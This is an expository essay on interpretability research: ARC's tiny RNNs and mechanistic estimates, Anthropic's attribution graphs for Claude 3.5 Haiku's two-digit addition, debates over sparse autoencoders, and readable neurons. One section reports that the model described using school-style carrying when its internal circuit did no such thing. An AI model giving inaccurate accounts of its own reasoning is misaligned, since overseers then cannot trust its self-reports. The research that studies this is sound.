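After the first number, the neurons hold relu(x₀) and relu(−x₀), the same pair as in the absolute-value network. Subtracting the second from the first gives x₀. W_hh does this subtraction with both signs, so after the second number the neurons hold relu(x₁ − x₀) and relu(x₀ − x₁). At most one of these is above zero, and it shows which number is larger and by how much. W_oh then gives the first position a score of x₁ − x₀ and the second a score of x₀ − x₁, so the position of the smaller number gets the higher score.

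The trained network works in nearly the same way. ARC rescales its neurons so that the input weights become exactly 1 and −1, which leaves the outputs unchanged. All ten weights then have the same signs as in the hand-built version but less tidy sizes. The two negative entries of W_hh lie between −1 and 0, and the two positive ones are 1 or more.

Let D be the second position's score minus the first's. D should be negative when x₀ is the smaller number and positive when x₁ is. As long as the same neurons stay on (above zero), D = a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where a₀ and a₁ are positive. In the plane of all pairs (x₀, x₁), a₀ and a₁ change only at certain lines through the origin, which divide the plane into six wedges.

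In four of the wedges, only one neuron is on at the end. Each of these wedges lies entirely on one side of the line x₀ = x₁, and D has the right sign throughout. In the other two wedges, both neurons are on and the line x₀ = x₁ runs through the wedge, so the network is reliable there only if a₀ and a₁ are almost equal. In the trained network, a₀ and a₁ agree to about 1 part in 2,048.

The network therefore errs only in two thin slivers, between the line x₀ = x₁ and the line where D changes sign. Pairs drawn from the bell curve are equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin, so the error rate is the fraction of a full turn that the slivers cover. That fraction is about 1 in 2π × 2¹¹, or 1 in 13,000, very close to the rate ARC measured by running the network.

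### Mechanistic estimates

For ARC, explaining why a network performs well means producing a mechanistic estimate of its accuracy, which is deduced from the network's structure. A sampling estimate instead generalises from the inputs that someone happened to try. ARC's *Competing with sampling* illustrates the difference. Suppose a rough argument suggests that a network's output averages zero, but someone runs it on 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. A sampling estimate of the average is 1. A mechanistic estimate counts those 100 cases as 1 and keeps all the others at zero until someone finds a structural reason why they should also give 1. ARC says it has no formal definition of "mechanistic".

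Some mechanistic estimates are worthless. If a network chooses between ten positions, 10% counts as a mechanistic estimate of its accuracy, even though producing it requires no analysis of the network. ARC therefore uses two tests to judge an estimate's quality.

One test of a mechanistic method is whether it estimates a network's accuracy at least as well as random sampling does with the same amount of computation. Running a network on N random inputs gives a measured accuracy whose expected squared error is the variance of a single result divided by N. The 432-parameter network is right 95.3% of the time, so the variance is 0.953 × 0.047, or about 0.045, and 10,000 runs typically give its accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. The analysis of the ten-parameter network passes the test easily, because it used only a handful of operations to reach a precision that would take sampling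 tens of thousands of runs.

ARC conjectures that passing is always possible, and calls this the matching sampling principle. For every network design, there should be an estimating algorithm that can match sampling at any computing budget, given a suitable explanation of the particular network. The explanation can be no longer than a fixed multiple of the length of the weights. In an early version of the principle, the explanation could just contain the answer, so ARC required the algorithm to do well on average over many randomly chosen questions about the same network.

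### Adding up the surprise

ARC's other test, surprise accounting, measures how much of a network's behaviour still looks like coincidence after an explanation is given. It measures surprise in bits, where one bit is the surprise of correctly calling a coin flip. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* demonstrates the method on a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that has eight inputs and always outputs TRUE. Without an explanation, the output for each of the 256 possible inputs is a separate coincidence worth one bit, so the total surprise is 256 bits.

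The last gate is an OR, which outputs TRUE three-quarters of the time on random inputs. Noting this adds 1 bit, because the gate could have been an AND, but it reduces the total to about 107 bits. One half of the circuit is also the exact negation of the other. Pointing out all the matching gates takes 23 bits and leaves nothing surprising, because "A or not A" is always true. The total counts both the facts an explanation points out and everything it leaves unexplained. Under this scheme, even a lookup table can be a good enough explanation if no other explanation has a lower total.

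The bill for the ten-parameter network is:

| What the explanation checks | Bits |
|---|---|
| The signs of the ten weights, and whether each of the four entries of W_hh is larger or smaller than 1 in size | 14 |
| Which of a₀ and a₁ is larger in each of the four wedges with one neuron on | 4 |
| That a₀ and a₁ agree to 1 part in 2¹¹ in each of the other two wedges (11 bits each) | 22 |
| Total | 40 |

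The estimate is almost exact, so there is practically no surprise left over. (The 4 bits look like double counting. In each of those four wedges, the ratio of a₀ to a₁ equals the size of one entry of W_hh, which the first row has already compared with 1. The total could then be 36, though ARC only says "around 40".)

ARC considers a network fully understood when the total surprise is no more than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the network. The reasoning is that training had to produce every coincidence that makes the network work, so a complete explanation shouldn't need more coincidences than training supplied. ARC thinks 40 bits plausibly meets this standard, since training probably had to make a₀ and a₁ nearly equal. But ARC did not measure the optimisation. It gives only an upper bound, the number of bits the weights take up, so full understanding is harder to check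 than the comparison with sampling.

### Thirty-two parameters

The analysis of the ten-parameter network was close to brute force, because it checked the wedges one by one. The number of such regions grows exponentially with the number of steps. In a much deeper network, checking them all would require more bits than the weights contain and take far longer than sampling.

The 32-parameter network handles three numbers and is right 98.5% of the time. ARC already considered a pure brute-force account of it inadequate, and used approximate symmetries in the network to reduce the number of separate checks. This led to two estimates that require different amounts of computation, depending on which symmetries they use. ARC could roughly match the efficiency of sampling. It believes it more or less fully understands the network, but is less sure than for the smaller one. ARC also used the analysis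 to build a better network by hand, with 99.99% accuracy.

### Running maxima in the 432-parameter network

Brute force is hopeless for 16 neurons and ten numbers, so ARC looked for features instead. After rescaling, it noticed that neurons 2 and 4 take almost no input from the other neurons. Their weights are close to 0, 1 or −1, and at each new number x they update roughly as follows:

```
new neuron 2 = relu(neuron 2 + neuron 4)
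new neuron 4 = relu(x - neuron 2 - neuron 4)
```

Suppose the list begins 1, 3, 2. After the 1, the two neurons hold 0 and 1. After the 3, they hold 1 and 2, and after the 2, they hold 3 and 0. Their sum is 1, then 3, then 3, which is the largest number so far. Neuron 2 holds the maximum as it stood one step earlier, and neuron 4 holds the amount by which the newest number beat it. (If every number so far is negative, the sum is zero.)

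Neurons 6 and 7 build on this pair. Neuron 7 computes the running maximum minus the newest number. Neuron 6 does nearly the same but uses only neuron 2. Because neuron 2 is one step out of date, neuron 6's maximum leaves out the number just before the newest. Neuron 1 combines these four neurons and leaves out the number two steps before the newest.

These leave-one-out maxima help find the second-largest number, because the maximum drops only when the largest number is left out, and it drops to the second largest. In the list 1, 3, 2, leaving out the 1 or the 2 gives a maximum of 3, but leaving out the 3 gives 2. ARC extended the idea to a hand-built network that computes all ten leave-one-out maxima and is right 99% of the time.

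This looks like the beginning of a readable algorithm. But ARC gives three reasons why it falls short of an explanation:

- The analysis relies on neurons with few strong connections. It covers five of the 16, and most of the other 11 are more densely connected.
- The hand-built network has 22 hidden neurons, and ARC could not match most of the trained network's neurons to them. It shows one way to do the task, which may not be how the trained network does it.
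- All the formulas are approximate. ARC did not work out the effect of the errors, which grow as the neurons become more complex.

The trained network gets nearly 5% of lists wrong and the hand-built one about 1%, so the hand-built network's algorithm doesn't account for most of the trained network's mistakes. The missing pieces matter because a mechanistic estimate would have to predict those mistakes from the weights.

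ARC has posed an open challenge to find a mechanistic method that estimates the network's accuracy as efficiently as sampling does. Because a single estimate could be right by luck, ARC suggests averaging the method's squared error over many copies of the network, each with enough noise added to its weights to change the accuracy noticeably.

### Two readers try

In the replies under *AlgZoo*, one reader described neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8. Before the newest number is added, the input to each neuron is approximately a weighted sum of the two largest numbers so far, with weights that depend on how long ago the largest appeared. The formula explained 99.2% of the variance in these values, though only about 95% for some subsets. It also fits ARC's account of neurons 1 and 6, because a leave-one-out maximum equals the largest number, or the second-largest if the largest is left out. The reader had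 only partly worked out how the network's weights produce the pattern, had not looked at most of the other neurons, and said the explanation was far from complete by ARC's standards.

Keane, another reader, tried to explain the whole network. Replacing every number except the largest two with zero raised accuracy to 100%, so the errors come from interference by the smaller numbers. Almost every ablation did serious damage, so few neurons were unused. In Keane's account, the hidden state moves along a spiral at each step, and the output weights convert its angle into a position. A smaller offset, about a quarter of the size, encodes whether the largest number came before or after the second largest.

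Someone then asked whether Keane could turn this into a mechanistic estimate by deducing the correlations from the weights instead of just observing them. Keane next worked out which neurons are on at each moment. With those known, the relus can be removed and a run of steps reduces to a single table of weights. This made the network's behaviour easier to analyse, but Keane did not post an estimate of its accuracy and was unsure whether the work met the request.

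### Is the standard too strict?

By ARC's standard, neither a formula that explains 99% of the variance in four neurons nor a hand-built network that does the same job is an explanation yet, though many interpretability researchers would be pleased with either. It is also odd to make so much depend on a number that a laptop can measure almost instantly by running the network.

But the standard is looser than formal proof. Gross, Agrawal, Chan and others proved lower bounds on the accuracy of a small transformer, and found that shorter proofs gave weaker bounds. ARC explains that a proof must allow for the worst possible interaction between a network's parts, even when the interaction is incidental. A mechanistic estimate may assume there is no such interaction until someone points one out. ARC's mechanistic estimates for the same transformer came much closer to the true accuracy than the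 proven bounds did.

ARC demands a number because it ultimately wants to predict failures too rare for sampling to find. It imagines a catastrophe that happens only if three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Estimating the combined probability by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs, but someone who knew that the conditions were independent could estimate each one separately, with about three million runs in all. A plausible explanation of what the neurons do is not enough for this purpose, because it may leave out the interactions that cause the failure.

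I think the standard is a reasonable test of whether anything is missing, but it doesn't test whether a person can understand the result. ARC expects that an explanation may be as long and incomprehensible as the network, and that an algorithm would read it instead of a person. In the discussion under *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano's post announcing a return as ARC's executive director, a reader asked what explaining a chess-playing network would involve. The answer was that the explanation should predict how often the network wins, with less computation than playing the games, but would not let anyone explain the rules of chess to a human. ARC calls its approach "ambitious" and "mechanistic" but perhaps not "interpretability". So a network could pass ARC's tests without anyone having a readable algorithm for it. Conversely, people can easily follow the leave-one-out maxima, but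 these don't yet yield an estimate.

### No accepted solution so far

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a solution to the 432-parameter challenge, with or without AI help. In a reply under *Returning to ARC*, ARC said that explaining the AlgZoo models "would be a huge milestone for us" and that no existing interpretability approach could handle them.

Another reader there claimed to have done it. According to a summary that the reader had the AI model Fable write, a tool called ATLAS computes the network's accuracy from its weights as 0.953019, exactly the figure from random sampling. The exact match is a reason for doubt, because random sampling is noisy, and getting the noise down to the sixth decimal place would take roughly 45 billion runs. The match would be automatic, however, if the tool had sorted the errors from one sample into categories and then added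 them up again. The reader is keeping the code private, citing possible misuse, so others can't check whether the tool did this.

ARC's own progress has been on untrained networks. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports estimates that clearly beat sampling when the weights are random and the layers are wide. ARC compares this to the base case of a proof by induction and expects the next step, following a network through training, to be much harder. It also expects recurrent networks to be harder than these MLPs, even with random weights, because they reuse the same weights at every step. One ARC researcher wrote in 2026 about identifying the structure that training adds, saying that the team did not have "a single non-trivial problem of this type we fully understand".

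Size alone doesn't explain the difficulty. *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (2026) analyzed constructed networks with up to 3,072 ReLU units and identified the removable units from the weights, almost never running the network. Those networks were designed, whereas the 432 weights came from training, which didn't require each neuron to have a separate job.

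AI systems may still make progress on this challenge, because it has a clear numerical score that they can try to improve. ARC is running a contest with at least $100,000 in prizes for better estimates on random networks, and it encourages entrants to use language models as much as they like.

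## Tracing how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two numbers

Nobody has fully explained ARC's 432 weights, and a commercial language model has billions. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic published a more modest kind of explanation for one such model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, by tracing the main steps from a single prompt to the model's next word. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to tasks ranging from medical diagnosis to planning a rhyme. The explanation of two-digit addition comes closest to a readable algorithm.

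### Learning a dictionary of features

Because many neurons are polysemantic, Anthropic's method describes the model in terms of learned features instead (though some researchers think neurons need no such untangling). The basic tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. For a list of activations x, a simple version computes:

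```
a     = relu(E·x + b)                   how strongly each feature is present
x_hat = D·a                             the list rebuilt from the features
loss  = |x - x_hat|² + λ·(a₁ + a₂ + …)
```

The loss is the sum of a reconstruction error, which is zero if the features rebuild x perfectly, and a sparsity penalty, which is λ times the sum of the features' activations. Suppose x is (3, 4). The directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) rebuild it exactly with activations of 3 and 4, for a penalty of 7λ. The single direction (0.6, 0.8) also rebuilds it exactly, with an activation of 5 and a penalty of 5λ. If this pattern is common, training will favour a dictionary that has one feature for it. The directions must have a fixed length, or the network could shrink the penalty by using longer directions and smaller activations. Raising λ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction.

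A sparse autoencoder shows what information is present at one point in a model, but not how the model computed it. A transcoder has nearly the same design but reads the input of an MLP block and predicts the block's output, so its features can stand in for the neurons. Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP output of that layer and all later ones. If x_ℓ is the stream at layer ℓ and y_ℓ is the real MLP output there, the transcoder computes:

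```
a_ℓ     = JumpReLU(E_ℓ·x_ℓ)
y_hat_ℓ = D_(1→ℓ)·a_1 + D_(2→ℓ)·a_2 + … + D_(ℓ→ℓ)·a_ℓ
loss    = Σ |y_hat_ℓ - y_ℓ|²  +  λ·Σ tanh(c·|D_i|·a_i)
```

JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. In the penalty, |D_i| is the size of everything that feature i writes. The tanh function rises at first and then levels off at 1, so a strongly active feature adds little more to the penalty than a moderately active one. The penalty therefore approximates the number of active features.

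The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token. Its normalised reconstruction error is 21.7%, so it misses a sizeable part of what the MLP blocks do. Ameisen and colleagues also tried replacing every MLP block of a smaller, 18-layer model with its transcoder. The most likely next token stayed the same on 50% of test prompts. (They left out prompts that the original model got wrong or found very easy.)

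### From features to an attribution graph

The replacement model changes half the answers, so it is a poor basis for explaining any one of them. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt. At every layer and token, they add an error term equal to whatever the features failed to reconstruct. They also fix the attention patterns and the divisors in layer normalisation at their values from the original model's run. The local model's output matches the original's exactly only because of the error terms, so the match is not evidence that the features are right.

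Fixing these values makes the interactions between features linear, so their contributions add up. If one feature has an activation of 2 and its connection to a later feature has a weight of 1.5, it contributes 3 to that feature's input. In an attribution graph, each such contribution is an arrow, and the nodes are the active features, the prompt's tokens, the error terms and the possible outputs. The contributions to a feature sum to its total input, which the threshold then turns into its activation.

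A short prompt can produce millions of arrows. An automatic procedure removes the nodes and arrows that matter least for the output. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. The result can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows. Researchers then label the features, group related ones by hand and draw a simpler diagram of the groups.

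### Two paths to 95

The prompt is `calc: 36+59=`, and the model completes it with 95. There are only 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99, so Ameisen and colleagues ran the model on all of them and plotted when each feature was active, instead of guessing its role from a few samples of text. In these plots, a feature that depends on the sum appears as diagonal stripes, and one that depends on the last digits appears as a regular grid.

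One path through the graph estimates the size of the answer. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activate a feature for that combination, which in turn activates a feature for "the sum is near 92". (The labels are approximate, so they don't add up exactly.) Another path works out the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a "6 + 9" feature, which activates "the sum ends in 5". The two results then combine to favour 95. The full graph has an additional path of medium precision, but the main idea fits in three lines:

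```
ones   = ONES_TABLE[a % 10, b % 10]         # 6 and 9 give 5
rough  = ROUGH_TABLE[about(a), about(b)]    # near 36 and near 60 give about 92
answer = the number ending in `ones` that is closest to `rough`     # 95
```

The last line gives the right answer whenever the estimate is within 4 of the true sum. With an estimate of 92, the candidates are 85, 95 and 105, and 95 is the closest. The method needs no carrying, because the estimate reflects the size of the whole sum.

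The features in the tables, such as "6 + 9", are necessary because a feature that reads the two numbers directly cannot single out a sum such as 5. Such a feature gets an input of the form p(a) + q(b) and is active if this exceeds a threshold. Suppose it were active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Its inputs for those two sums add up to p(1) + q(4) + p(2) + q(3), which is also the total for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If the first two inputs are above the threshold, at least one of the other two must be as well, so the feature would also be active for a sum of 4 or 6. The network can avoid this by detecting particular pairs first. A feature for "the sum ends in 5" can then take its input from "6 + 9", "7 + 8" and the other pairs that qualify.

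The three lines of code are much less precise than the programs that Huang and colleagues extracted from small transformers. `about` has no exact definition, and the model doesn't pick the closest number in one step. Features for the sum's size raise the scores of a range of numbers, and features for its last digit raise the scores of numbers ending in 5, so both raise the score of 95. Ameisen and colleagues describe the addition as several heuristics working in parallel, not "a coherent procedural program with a single confident output". In the 18-layer model, 2,931 features play a prominent part in two-digit addition.

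Kantamneni and Tegmark describe the same ability differently. They found that language models represent a number partly by its size and partly by its remainders after division by 2, 5, 10 and 100. This is consistent with several clocks running at once, each much like the single clock in the network that adds modulo 113. The transcoder features look like high- and low-precision versions of this method, and Ameisen and colleagues say these features may not be the simplest way to divide up the computation.

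### The model's own explanation

Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model how it had reached 95. It answered that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens to get 9. This is the method taught in schools:

```
ones  = (6 + 9) % 10           # 5
carry = (6 + 9) // 10          # 1
tens  = 3 + 5 + carry          # 9
```

Both programs return 95, but the school method needs the carry from the ones before it can compute the tens digit. The method in the graph estimates the size of the sum and computes its last digit in parallel. To check whether the longer conversation had changed the method, Lindsey and colleagues made a graph for that prompt too and found the same groups of features.

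The model's account therefore appears to be a confabulation. Lindsey and colleagues explain that a model learns to add and to describe addition through separate processes during training. Its descriptions imitate what people wrote in the training text about their own methods. The graph shows no sign of carrying, but it can't entirely rule it out because the error terms hide part of the computation.

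### Testing the graph by intervention

An attribution graph describes the replacement model, so Ameisen and colleagues tested it by changing features inside Claude 3.5 Haiku itself. They set a group of features to the negative of its usual value and recorded the downstream effects. Doing this to the features for a number ending in 6 weakened the whole last-digit path, and the model answered 98 with high confidence. The final 8 is the digit it would get if it used the 9 twice, since 9 + 9 = 18.

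The school method would also turn 9 + 9 into an 8 with 1 to carry, so the answer of 98 doesn't show which method the model uses. Better evidence comes from the features for size, including "the sum is near 92", which stayed mostly intact. Flipping the features for rough size weakened the estimate but didn't change the last digit. The paths for rough size and the last digit are therefore largely independent.

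The explanation isn't precise enough to predict every result. By the same reasoning, suppressing the 9 should leave 6 + 6 and give an answer ending in 2, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into the case that fits the explanation.

More persuasive evidence comes from text that doesn't look like arithmetic. The "6 + 9" feature is also active just before the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's volumes count up from 1959, and 1959 + 36 is 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for "9 + 9", the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. The model seems to reuse one small table wherever it needs to add.

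The interventions are fairly coarse tests. The researchers usually change many features at once, keep the attention patterns fixed, and report the range of layers where the effect was largest. Across many prompts, the strength of the connection between two features in the graph correlated at 0.72 with the effect of removing the earlier one. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change to the real model and the local replacement, the effects were similar one layer later but diverged more and more in later layers.

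### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, which include addition, the graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

The biggest gap is in how the method handles attention. Because the method copies the attention patterns from the original run, a graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why the model attended to those tokens. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", the graph shows only that the model predicts "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier. It leaves out the mechanism that found "Sally", an induction head like the one Huang and colleagues recovered, which looks for what followed "Aunt" last time. For a multiple-choice question, the graph shows that the model answers "B" because something marked B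 as correct, but not how the model worked that out. Kamath and colleagues later extended the method to attention. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, call this progress but say the results are not usually simple, because the computation is spread across many heads.

The error terms are also a problem because they have no explanation and no incoming arrows. On one request for malware, written with scrambled letters, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so nobody could trace why the model refused. The graphs also omit features that are inactive because something suppressed them, even though a model can make up a fact because its "can't answer" feature was suppressed.

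A graph also covers only one prompt. The transcoder's weights between features are fixed, so in principle they should describe the model on every input. But millions of features share one residual stream, so many pairs have large weights between them although they are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues could read most of the connections when they limited the analysis to addition, but found them hard to understand elsewhere. A transcoder may also work differently from the model, even where its outputs match the model's exactly. For example, features for Copenhagen and Denmark may reinforce each other over several layers of the model, and a cross-layer transcoder can compress this chain into one step.

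Researchers can also mislabel features. Ameisen and colleagues looked at samples of ordinary text and mistook a "6 + 9" feature for one that represents "the sum ends in 5". They found the mistake only when they looked at plots of all 10,000 sums. Most topics have no such complete set of inputs, and the researchers ask how much worse the mistakes must be for features that distinguish dozens of subtly different kinds of refusal.

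Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen report that other groups have since rebuilt the method for open models such as Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B, so outsiders can now make their own graphs.

### The case against sparse autoencoders

The method assumes that the learned features are the ones the model really uses. In the same month as Anthropic's papers, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published results that made them doubt this assumption. They reasoned that if sparse autoencoders find a model's real concepts, those concepts should help with a practical task. They tested this on detecting harmful requests.

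The baseline was a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the model's activations, with the weights fitted to labelled examples. It was trained on about 4,000 prompts and tested on others that used new data sets and new jailbreaks (tricks for getting around a model's safeguards). The probe scored 0.999 on the new kinds of prompt, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A detector that used a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training data. With about 20 features, it did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse than the probe on new ones. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

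Smith and colleagues had expected the opposite, because a detector built from a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to learn accidental patterns. They also trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations. It scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower on new prompts than the probe trained on the original activations, so the autoencoder had discarded some relevant information. The team then made fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

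One possible explanation for the result is that "harmful intent" is not a simple combination of a few concepts in the model, in which case even a perfect dictionary would do badly. The comparison was also slightly unfair to the autoencoders. The team had used them to discover that only the harmless training prompts contained questions, and fixed this before training the probes, which would otherwise have learned the same misleading clue. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, a broader study of probing, found that simple methods could also catch such flaws. In that study, autoencoders performed best on some individual data sets, but adding them to a set of standard methods did not consistently improve results.

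In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues tested four leading designs on artificial data made from known features, so they could check how many of those features each design recovered. Three of the four recovered only 7–9% of the true features while explaining about 71% of the variation in the data. A low reconstruction error is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary has found the true features.

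*The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising* defends sparse autoencoders, calling the turn against them an overcorrection. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, by the same team as the probing study, argues that future versions may prove useful, but that this is no reason to think well of current ones. Smith and colleagues still recommend autoencoders for exploring unexpected behaviour, where nobody knows in advance what to train a probe for. Goodfire, an interpretability company, also lists an October 2025 commercial project with Rakuten that uses autoencoder features to detect personal data.

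None of these results directly contradicts the addition circuit. Ameisen and colleagues checked its features on every sum in the range, and swapping one feature for another changed a date in the expected way. Few other features have been checked as thoroughly, so the addition circuit is a poor guide to how reliable the rest of the dictionary is.

### Splitting the weights instead

Parameter decomposition splits up the weights themselves, so it does not rely on a substitute network. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) splits each table of weights into simple pieces that add up to the original. Each piece reads one direction in the activations and writes to one direction. The pieces are trained so that each input needs as few as possible and the rest can be removed in any combination, even one chosen to do the most damage. Only testing the removal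 of all the unneeded pieces at once would be too weak, because two important pieces among them could cancel each other out.

They applied this to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Of 38,912 possible pieces, about 10,000 ended up in use, and an average token needed 205. Unlike transcoders, the method also handles attention, and it found pieces that span several heads. But with only the needed pieces switched on, the model predicted text no better than the original had after about 12% of its training. The pieces also failed the toughest tests. A short search for damaging combinations changed the output moderately, while a search eight times as long destroyed it. (Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete resistance isn't necessarily desirable.)

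*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, September 2026) suggests that parameter decomposition is not yet ready for models people care about, although the team had called it more or less ready in a post about *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. Cao and colleagues showed an AI judge four texts on which a piece of the weights was active and one text from a different piece, and asked it to pick the odd one out. On a weight table from Gemma-2-2B, pieces from Bushnaq and colleagues' method scored 0.20, no better than guessing, while pieces from Cao and colleagues' own method scored 0.62. They also ran their method on a model with 8 billion parameters. Their method ties each piece of the weights to a learned feature of the activations, so it brings back much of what parameter decomposition was meant to replace. The comparison covered only one table in each of three models,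 though Cao and colleagues also used their method across several layers to recover parts of the name-completing circuit that Wang and colleagues had described.

### Training networks with few connections

Another option is to train a network that is easier to take apart. In November 2025, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI described transformers they had trained on Python code, setting all but the largest weights in each table to zero after every training step. The sparsest models kept about 1 in 1,000 weights. This leaves each neuron with only a few connections. The circuits for 20 simple tasks were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

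One circuit, with 12 nodes and 9 connections, closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. An early neuron detects either kind of mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head attends to wherever the first neuron was active and copies the second neuron's value. This circuit is as readable as the programs from the small transformers, and it comes from a model that also learned to predict code in general.

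Such an explanation can help predict failures. Another circuit detects whether a list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. Gao and colleagues realised that a very long list would dilute the average, and the model did close long nested lists wrongly. Long lists caused the same error in ordinary models of similar ability.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary ones of comparable ability, and Gao and colleagues doubt that sparse models will ever match the most capable models. Making a model of a given size sparser also makes it less capable. Larger models improve this trade-off, but nobody had kept the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Gao and colleagues explained three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. To apply the method to existing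 models, they trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with learned translations between their activations. Changing the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model then changed the ordinary model's output as expected, but this was a preliminary test on a four-layer model.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends the idea to single weights. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained one at a time, unlike the weights of ordinary models.

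Building a model to be interpretable can take much less computing power if only part of it has to be interpretable. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) trained Steerling-8B, whose output passes through a layer of concepts that people can name. It scored within about 10% of the average of similar-sized models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. The concept layer sits between an ordinary transformer and the output, so it can show which concepts led to a word, but the steps that produced those concepts remain as hard to read as in any other model.

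## Whether single neurons are readable parts

Researchers built sparse autoencoders and transcoders because they believed a network's own neurons were too tangled to read. In late 2026 several groups published evidence that this belief is largely wrong for recent language models. If they are right, researchers can study a model directly, without training a second network to approximate it.

Most of this evidence concerns labels, which are short descriptions of what single neurons do. To recover an algorithm, a reader would also need to know how the neurons connect. In Olah's line `y = x + 5`, for example, labels would give the meanings of x and y but not the rule that computes y from x.

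### How GPT-4 described GPT-2's neurons

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had OpenAI's GPT-4 describe all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model. Their method has three steps:

1. Explain: GPT-4 reads excerpts of text on which the neuron was very active, with the activation marked at each token, and writes a short description.
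2. Simulate: GPT-4 gets only the description and some other excerpts, and predicts the neuron's activation at every token.
3. Score: a program calculates the correlation between the predicted and the real activations.

If s is the predicted activation at a token, a is the real one, and s̄ and ā are their averages, the correlation is:

score = Σ(s − s̄)(a − ā) / √(Σ(s − s̄)² × Σ(a − ā)²)

A score of 1 means the two sets of numbers rise and fall in exact proportion, and 0 means they have no linear relation. Suppose a neuron responds equally to cats and cars, but GPT-4 describes it as "cats". For the sentence "the cat chased the car", the real activations might be 0, 6, 0, 0, 6 and the predictions from that description 0, 10, 0, 0, 0. The score is 0.61, although the description covers only half of what the neuron does.

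Only about 1.7% of the neurons scored above 0.7, the level at which the predictions account for roughly half of the variation in the real activations. The test included texts chosen because the neuron was very active on them. On random text alone, the share fell to about 0.2%.

These low scores were partly due to the explainer, GPT-4. It was given mainly texts on which a neuron was strongly active and few on which it was inactive, so its descriptions were often too broad. Bills and colleagues raised the scores by asking GPT-4 to come up with counterexamples and then revise its description using the neuron's activations on them. More capable explainer models also scored higher, and people still wrote better descriptions than GPT-4. The target model's design also contributed to the low scores, since training models with a different activation function (the fixed function inside each neuron)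 improved them.

A description could also score highly and still be wrong. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) applied two stricter tests to GPT-4's descriptions. The first checked whether a neuron was active on all texts that mention the described concept and no others. The second changed the neuron's activation to see whether the model used the neuron to carry that concept. Even for the descriptions GPT-4 was most confident about, the first test found high error rates, and the second found that the neurons had little or no causal effect on how the model used the concept.

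### A second look at the cat-and-car neuron

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that researchers had misread the best-known evidence against neurons being readable. Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had the original idea for the OpenAI study and helped produce some of that evidence.

The evidence comes from InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network. One of its neurons responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and it became the standard example of a polysemantic neuron. If superposition is the cause, the network assigned cats and cars to the same neuron only because they don't interfere with each other. It could just as well have paired cats with something else, so a reader who knows one thing a neuron responds to can infer almost nothing about the others. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises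 an article in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now interprets the neuron as detecting a V shape that both kinds of picture contain.

In another famous case, a car detector's output seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. Olah and Cammarata found this circuit in 2019 and thought the network was storing "car" among the dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination. This is a good argument against the storage interpretation, since the network couldn't use the stored information unless later neurons recovered it. Cammarata also knows of no other published circuit with the structure this interpretation requires.

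In the most informative experiment, Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with design improvements that other researchers had since developed to help deep layers learn, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret in the original network, but between 99% and 100% were in the retrained one. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also mostly readable. The smaller versions used broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had a neuron for each kind. The superposition account implies that they should instead have packed more unrelated things into each neuron.

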